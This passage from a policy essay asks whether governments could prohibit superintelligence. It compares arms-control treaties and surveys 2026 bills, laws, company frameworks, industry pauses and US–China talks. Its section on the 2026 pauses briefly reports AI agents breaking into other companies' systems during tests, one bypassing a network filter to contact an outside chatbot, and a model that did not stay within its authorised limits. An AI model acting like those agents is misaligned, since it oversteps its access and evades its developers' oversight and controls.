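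Katzke and Futerman see a related problem for any country that hopes to win a race in secret. Rivals that can spy on the project can steal the results and keep up, while rivals that can't may attack out of fear of what they cannot see. This argument makes racing look less attractive, but it also means that deterrence could fail violently. A treaty would at least let governments agree in advance on what counts as a violation and which responses are legitimate.

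Some analysts would rather prepare for advanced AI than restrict it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. These preparations would be useful whether or not governments reached an agreement, but they would not help much against a superintelligence that could defeat them.

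### What earlier agreements achieved

Supporters of a treaty often note that rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. Hunt mentions that 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and says that such agreements have demonstrably made the world safer. The records of these agreements differ considerably.

| Agreement | Membership | Verification | Violations | Outcome |
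|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970) | About 190 states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | International inspectors account for nuclear material | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nearly 190 states | No inspectorate | A huge secret Soviet programme | No state openly has biological weapons |
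| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 193 states | Declarations and inspections, including of private factories | Syria used sarin after joining | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023 |
| Restraint on human cloning | No binding global treaty, but dozens of national bans | None internationally | None confirmed | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Miotti mentions that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but the treaty cannot be the only reason, because it was not in force for the first 25 of those years. Nuclear-armed countries also deter one another, while a superintelligence that nobody controlled might not be deterred by anything.

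The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, which made it easier for them to accept. An agreement on superintelligence could not let any country keep one, because even one could endanger everybody. The world has also survived North Korea's decision to leave the treaty and build a bomb, but a limit on superintelligence might not survive a single successful violation.

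An agreement that allowed AGI but banned superintelligence would share a weakness with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, including the means to enrich uranium. A country that enriches uranium legally gets much closer to a bomb, and inspectors have to notice if it goes further. A country with legal AGI would similarly be closer to superintelligence, but to go further it might only need to change what its software was doing.

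The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best argument against relying on promises. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty, then expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted for almost two decades. Outsiders suspected it, especially after an accident at a military site released anthrax in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Russia did not admit the programme existed until 1992. A small AI research team would be easier to hide than a programme of that size.

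The comparison also makes an AI ban look more achievable than it is, because biological weapons were never very useful to armies, and governments expect far more from AI. Biological weapons act slowly and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States had given them up before the treaty existed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can enter private factories without driving companies out of business. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator, but none ever has, partly because it would be a serious political step. MIRI's draft relies on similar inspections, which would not help much during a training run of a few weeks if members were afraid to request them. The precedent is also imperfect because chemical weapons have conventional substitutes and an attack with them kills a limited number of people.

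Human cloning is the only one of the four technologies on which the world held back before anyone had used it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many governments banned attempts to create a cloned child soon afterwards. The bans needed little enforcement, because a cloned child would bring a country neither wealth nor military power, and most people found the idea repellent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies, despite a similar consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children were born.

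None of these precedents involved a technology as profitable as AI, as easy to copy, and as dangerous to the country that broke the rules. The precedents make it plausible that governments could agree on a limit and that most would keep it, but they give much less reason to expect that nobody would break it for decades, which a limit on superintelligence might require.

### Whether a ban is necessary

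Critics also argue that states would be wrong to join. A 2026 reply to Miotti's article, also in Persuasion, called proposals like his unrealistic and ineffectual. It accepted that AI needs regulation and independent experts to test powerful systems, but called superintelligence largely a science-fiction fantasy.

The reply makes three main objections. First, intelligence is a range of different skills that may not be measurable, so the idea of a machine exceeding human intelligence makes little sense. Second, self-improvement is not new, since programmers have long used software to write software, and like almost every other process, it eventually reaches a limit. Third, AI systems will not develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

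The difficulty of measuring intelligence complicates a treaty, but it does not remove the danger. A system could be extraordinarily good at computer attacks, persuasion and AI research even if no one could place its intelligence on a single scale. AI systems also now do part of the research that produces their successors, unlike compilers, which only translate instructions into machine code. This self-improvement will surely reach a limit, but the limit could be far above human ability.

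Whether AI does what people ask matters more than whether it hates them. Rendall and colleagues worry that a superintelligence might harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company while trying to complete a test. The reply suggests that users can now inspect a chatbot's deliberations by opening its "thinking" display. Miotti, however, thinks developers understand very little about their models, and cites Amodei's estimate that they understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside one.

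The reply is more persuasive about the benefits a ban would give up. AI that could design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine, and it might help with asteroids, climate change or failures of the food supply. Miotti wants to prohibit only superintelligence, but any cautious limit would also block some useful and harmless systems.

A ban could do political harm too. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that people may regret this once the fear passes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course creates more. A government that can inspect every large computer and question AI researchers could misuse both powers, so the agreement would need courts and legislatures to oversee the inspectors.

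Much of this dispute is about p, the probability that also determines whether a state should cheat. If the reply is right, p is close to zero, so countries gain nothing from restraint and each has good reason to build the best AI it can. If Miotti is right, p is high enough that a ban is in states' own interest. Governments can sign a treaty without settling the question, but those that privately agree with the reply will be most tempted to break it.

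## How far existing laws and commitments go

An effective limit on superintelligence would have to define a threshold, be legally binding, include a way to check compliance, and cover every country that could build superintelligence. No measure in force does all four. Efforts by campaigners, legislators, governments and AI companies in 2025 and 2026 included statements, bills, an accord, diplomatic talks and several actual pauses. Most aimed to slow AI down or make it safer, and only a few would prohibit superintelligence.

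### Slowing AI or prohibiting superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A prohibition using this definition would still allow AGI and many much more capable systems. The statement has no legal force, and it includes no test for whether a system meets the definition.

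In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A letter from AI company employees has nearly the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Global cooperation requires China's participation, and its foreign ministry responded to the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

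People who would slow AI rather than prohibit superintelligence tend to expect a great deal from AI. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that in New York that month, Altman said AI could bring a renaissance of creativity or an industrial revolution of upheaval, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously has a reason to want more time without giving up the benefits. Slowing down also has the practical advantage of not requiring a definition of superintelligence first.

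The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two supporters of a prohibition who work at AI companies. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that people shouldn't be playing such games.

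A slower pace would only postpone superintelligence. At half the recent pace, the seven years of progress that might separate AGI from DeepMind's version of ASI would take 14. A prohibition could in principle last indefinitely, but it requires a threshold that inspectors can recognise, and nobody has one yet. Someone who wants AGI without superintelligence therefore has reason to want both a pace slow enough to develop better tests and a law that stops developers when the tests show they are close to superintelligence.

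### Two bills that would prohibit superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules and a way of reviewing models. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a forced and permanent end to the business.

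The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. In both versions, AI also counts as superintelligent if it is able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

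The first version would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, because it covers AI that only matches human performance. Read strictly, it might also ban models already on sale, which the new department would then have to destroy. The second version leaves room for AGI, but perhaps only a little, because the first AGI will probably already be superhuman at many tasks. Much would also depend on whether "human" means a typical person or the best person in each field.

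The summary's definition also covers AI that somebody could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. This is sensible, because a law that applied only to the model as first trained would miss later improvements. But a company would have to predict what other people might do with its model.

Casar has said that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). If the final text does this effectively, the bill would address the moment when a company hands its research over to AI, which most other measures don't address and which may be the last easy opportunity to prevent an accident.

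The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, which Republicans control. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The British bill came first. Miotti's group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. As Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes it, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

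This definition works much better for permitting AGI while banning superintelligence, because it makes no comparison with human performance. An AGI that could run an office but could not get around the police or the army would be legal. But nobody can safely test whether a system could subvert a government, so a company might learn that it had broken the law only after its system had subverted one. A specialised hacking program might also meet the definition without being broadly intelligent.

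Sobel's bill partly makes up for this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. That power could matter more in practice than the definition. Ministers would have to decide how much computing or which research counts as a precursor, whereas MIRI's draft treaty specifies this in numbers.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the next debate for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support because bills from individual MPs rarely become law. The government has also rejected the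 idea of an emergency "kill switch".

Both bills would commit their governments to seeking an international prohibition, but neither could impose one. An American ban would matter far more than a British one, because most of the leading developers are American. But Chinese companies could soon catch up if the United States stopped alone.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual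 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European threshold is ten times MIRI's proposed limit, but crossing it only brings extra duties, whereas crossing MIRI's limit would be illegal. A company that carried out those duties could legally use 10²⁷ or even 10³⁰ FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, but even a much lower one would not limit how much compute a company could use.

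The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, as well as AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that kept a powerful model in-house and used it to design a successor could therefore stay largely outside the Act. This is a serious gap, because automated AI research would probably begin inside a company, with unreleased models.

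California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers part of this gap. Large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP have to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using those models internally. The state might therefore learn about a dangerous research programme before any product existed. But it would mostly receive the company's conclusions, and the law does not prohibit any level of capability.

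The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order under which developers can share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

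Despite its name, the accord sets no limit on how capable AI may become, and no court can enforce it. The outside auditors could still be useful, because regular access to a company's internal models might let them notice a dangerous jump in ability months before the public does. But an auditor who found that a company was close to superintelligence would have no rule to apply and no power to stop the work.

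### Company rules and the pauses of 2026

AI companies also have safety frameworks that set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, includes a threshold relevant to accidental superintelligence. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain, for several months, a pace of progress at which each new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

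The second test could give its warning too late. In the simple model of automated research described earlier, a company whose research went five times as fast from the start would close a thousandfold gap in resources in about seven months if the feedback loop was strong, or just under two years if it was weak. In the faster case, the company would spend much of that time confirming that it had crossed the line. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

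Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is understandable in a race, but the promise is now least likely to apply when several companies are close together, which is also when each has the least time for safety work.

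Companies nevertheless stopped some of their work several times in 2026:

- In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
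- Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.
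- OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Sanders's office was too harsh when it said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their statements about pausing. OpenAI stopped training its best models more than once, which is expensive. These pauses also suggest that a company can halt much of its work within days, as a treaty would require.

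But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. At the recent rate of progress, even a complete two-week halt would hold AI back by only about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The companies were also mostly responding to AI that had got out of control, or that they thought might. They might not have paused for a model that became far more capable without attacking anyone.

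### Governments and companies that reject a limit

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said "We will only encourage superintelligence" and promised not to rein it in. He also rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". He thinks AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the United States has to stay ahead of China. After visiting China in November, he was more open to regulation, but only if it was moderate and would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

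Trump may not have meant superintelligence in the usual sense. He has told his administration to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His promise may mean only that he will encourage AI. If American documents can use the term for an ordinary chatbot, a law or treaty banning superintelligence will have to define it precisely to make clear what is banned.

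Several companies use "superintelligence" in its usual sense. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to look beyond AGI to superintelligence, and later that year Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wants AI researchers to leave the "default path". He did not call for a ban, but Representative Yassamin Ansari, who shared the essay, did.

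### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China calls it a dialogue on AI, though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

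The channel might be useful during a crisis, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into a hospital's computers in the other. According to the technology analyst Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. These arrangements could later help with verification, because officials on both sides would have some practice at exchanging sensitive facts about AI. But each government would choose which incidents to disclose, and neither would gain the right to inspect anything.

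Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, which an agreement to limit it would need first.

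The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent said both leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the summit includes this understanding. Even if both armies kept to it, it would limit how they used AI but not how capable the AI could become, since a superintelligence could advise a general who made every final decision.

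Chinese state media reported that Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration to the same effect, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Governments can easily agree on this principle, because even one that wants to build superintelligence can say it intends to control it. Aguirre welcomed the declaration and other calls for slower progress, but wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

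The US and China kept competing alongside the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which might later be harder for inspectors to monitor. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

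Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent had said that the two governments would share methods of testing AI and create the alert channel in the next round of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had confirmed the round for 27 November. Its outcome is not yet known. Shared testing methods would be valuable because a limit based on capabilities would require both countries to measure those capabilities in the same way.

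### What no measure yet provides

The table compares the measures by the four functions that a working limit needs.

| Measure | Defined line | Binding force | Verification | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A description, but no test | None | None | Worldwide appeal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Human performance, or the power to disempower humanity | Only if it passes | A new federal department | United States |
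| Sobel's bill | Ability to overcome human authorities | Only if it passes | Monitoring of precursors | United Kingdom |
| Amodei's proposal | None | None | Evaluators inside companies | Companies that take part |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, which triggers duties | Yes | The Commission can evaluate models | Mainly models on the EU market |
| White House accord | None | None | External auditors | Six American companies |
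| Company frameworks | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | None | Mostly the companies themselves | One company each |
| US–China dialogue | None | None | None | The two leading countries |

The first two functions exist in part. Legislators have written definitions of superintelligence, but no country has adopted one as law. The European Union can enforce rules on powerful models and inspect some of the models companies sell there, but its rules set no maximum.

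No existing law or commitment lets rival governments verify what the other is doing, or sets a limit that applies to every country capable of building superintelligence. American and Chinese inspectors cannot enter each other's data centres to look for forbidden training runs. Neither country would break an international agreement by starting to build a superintelligence.
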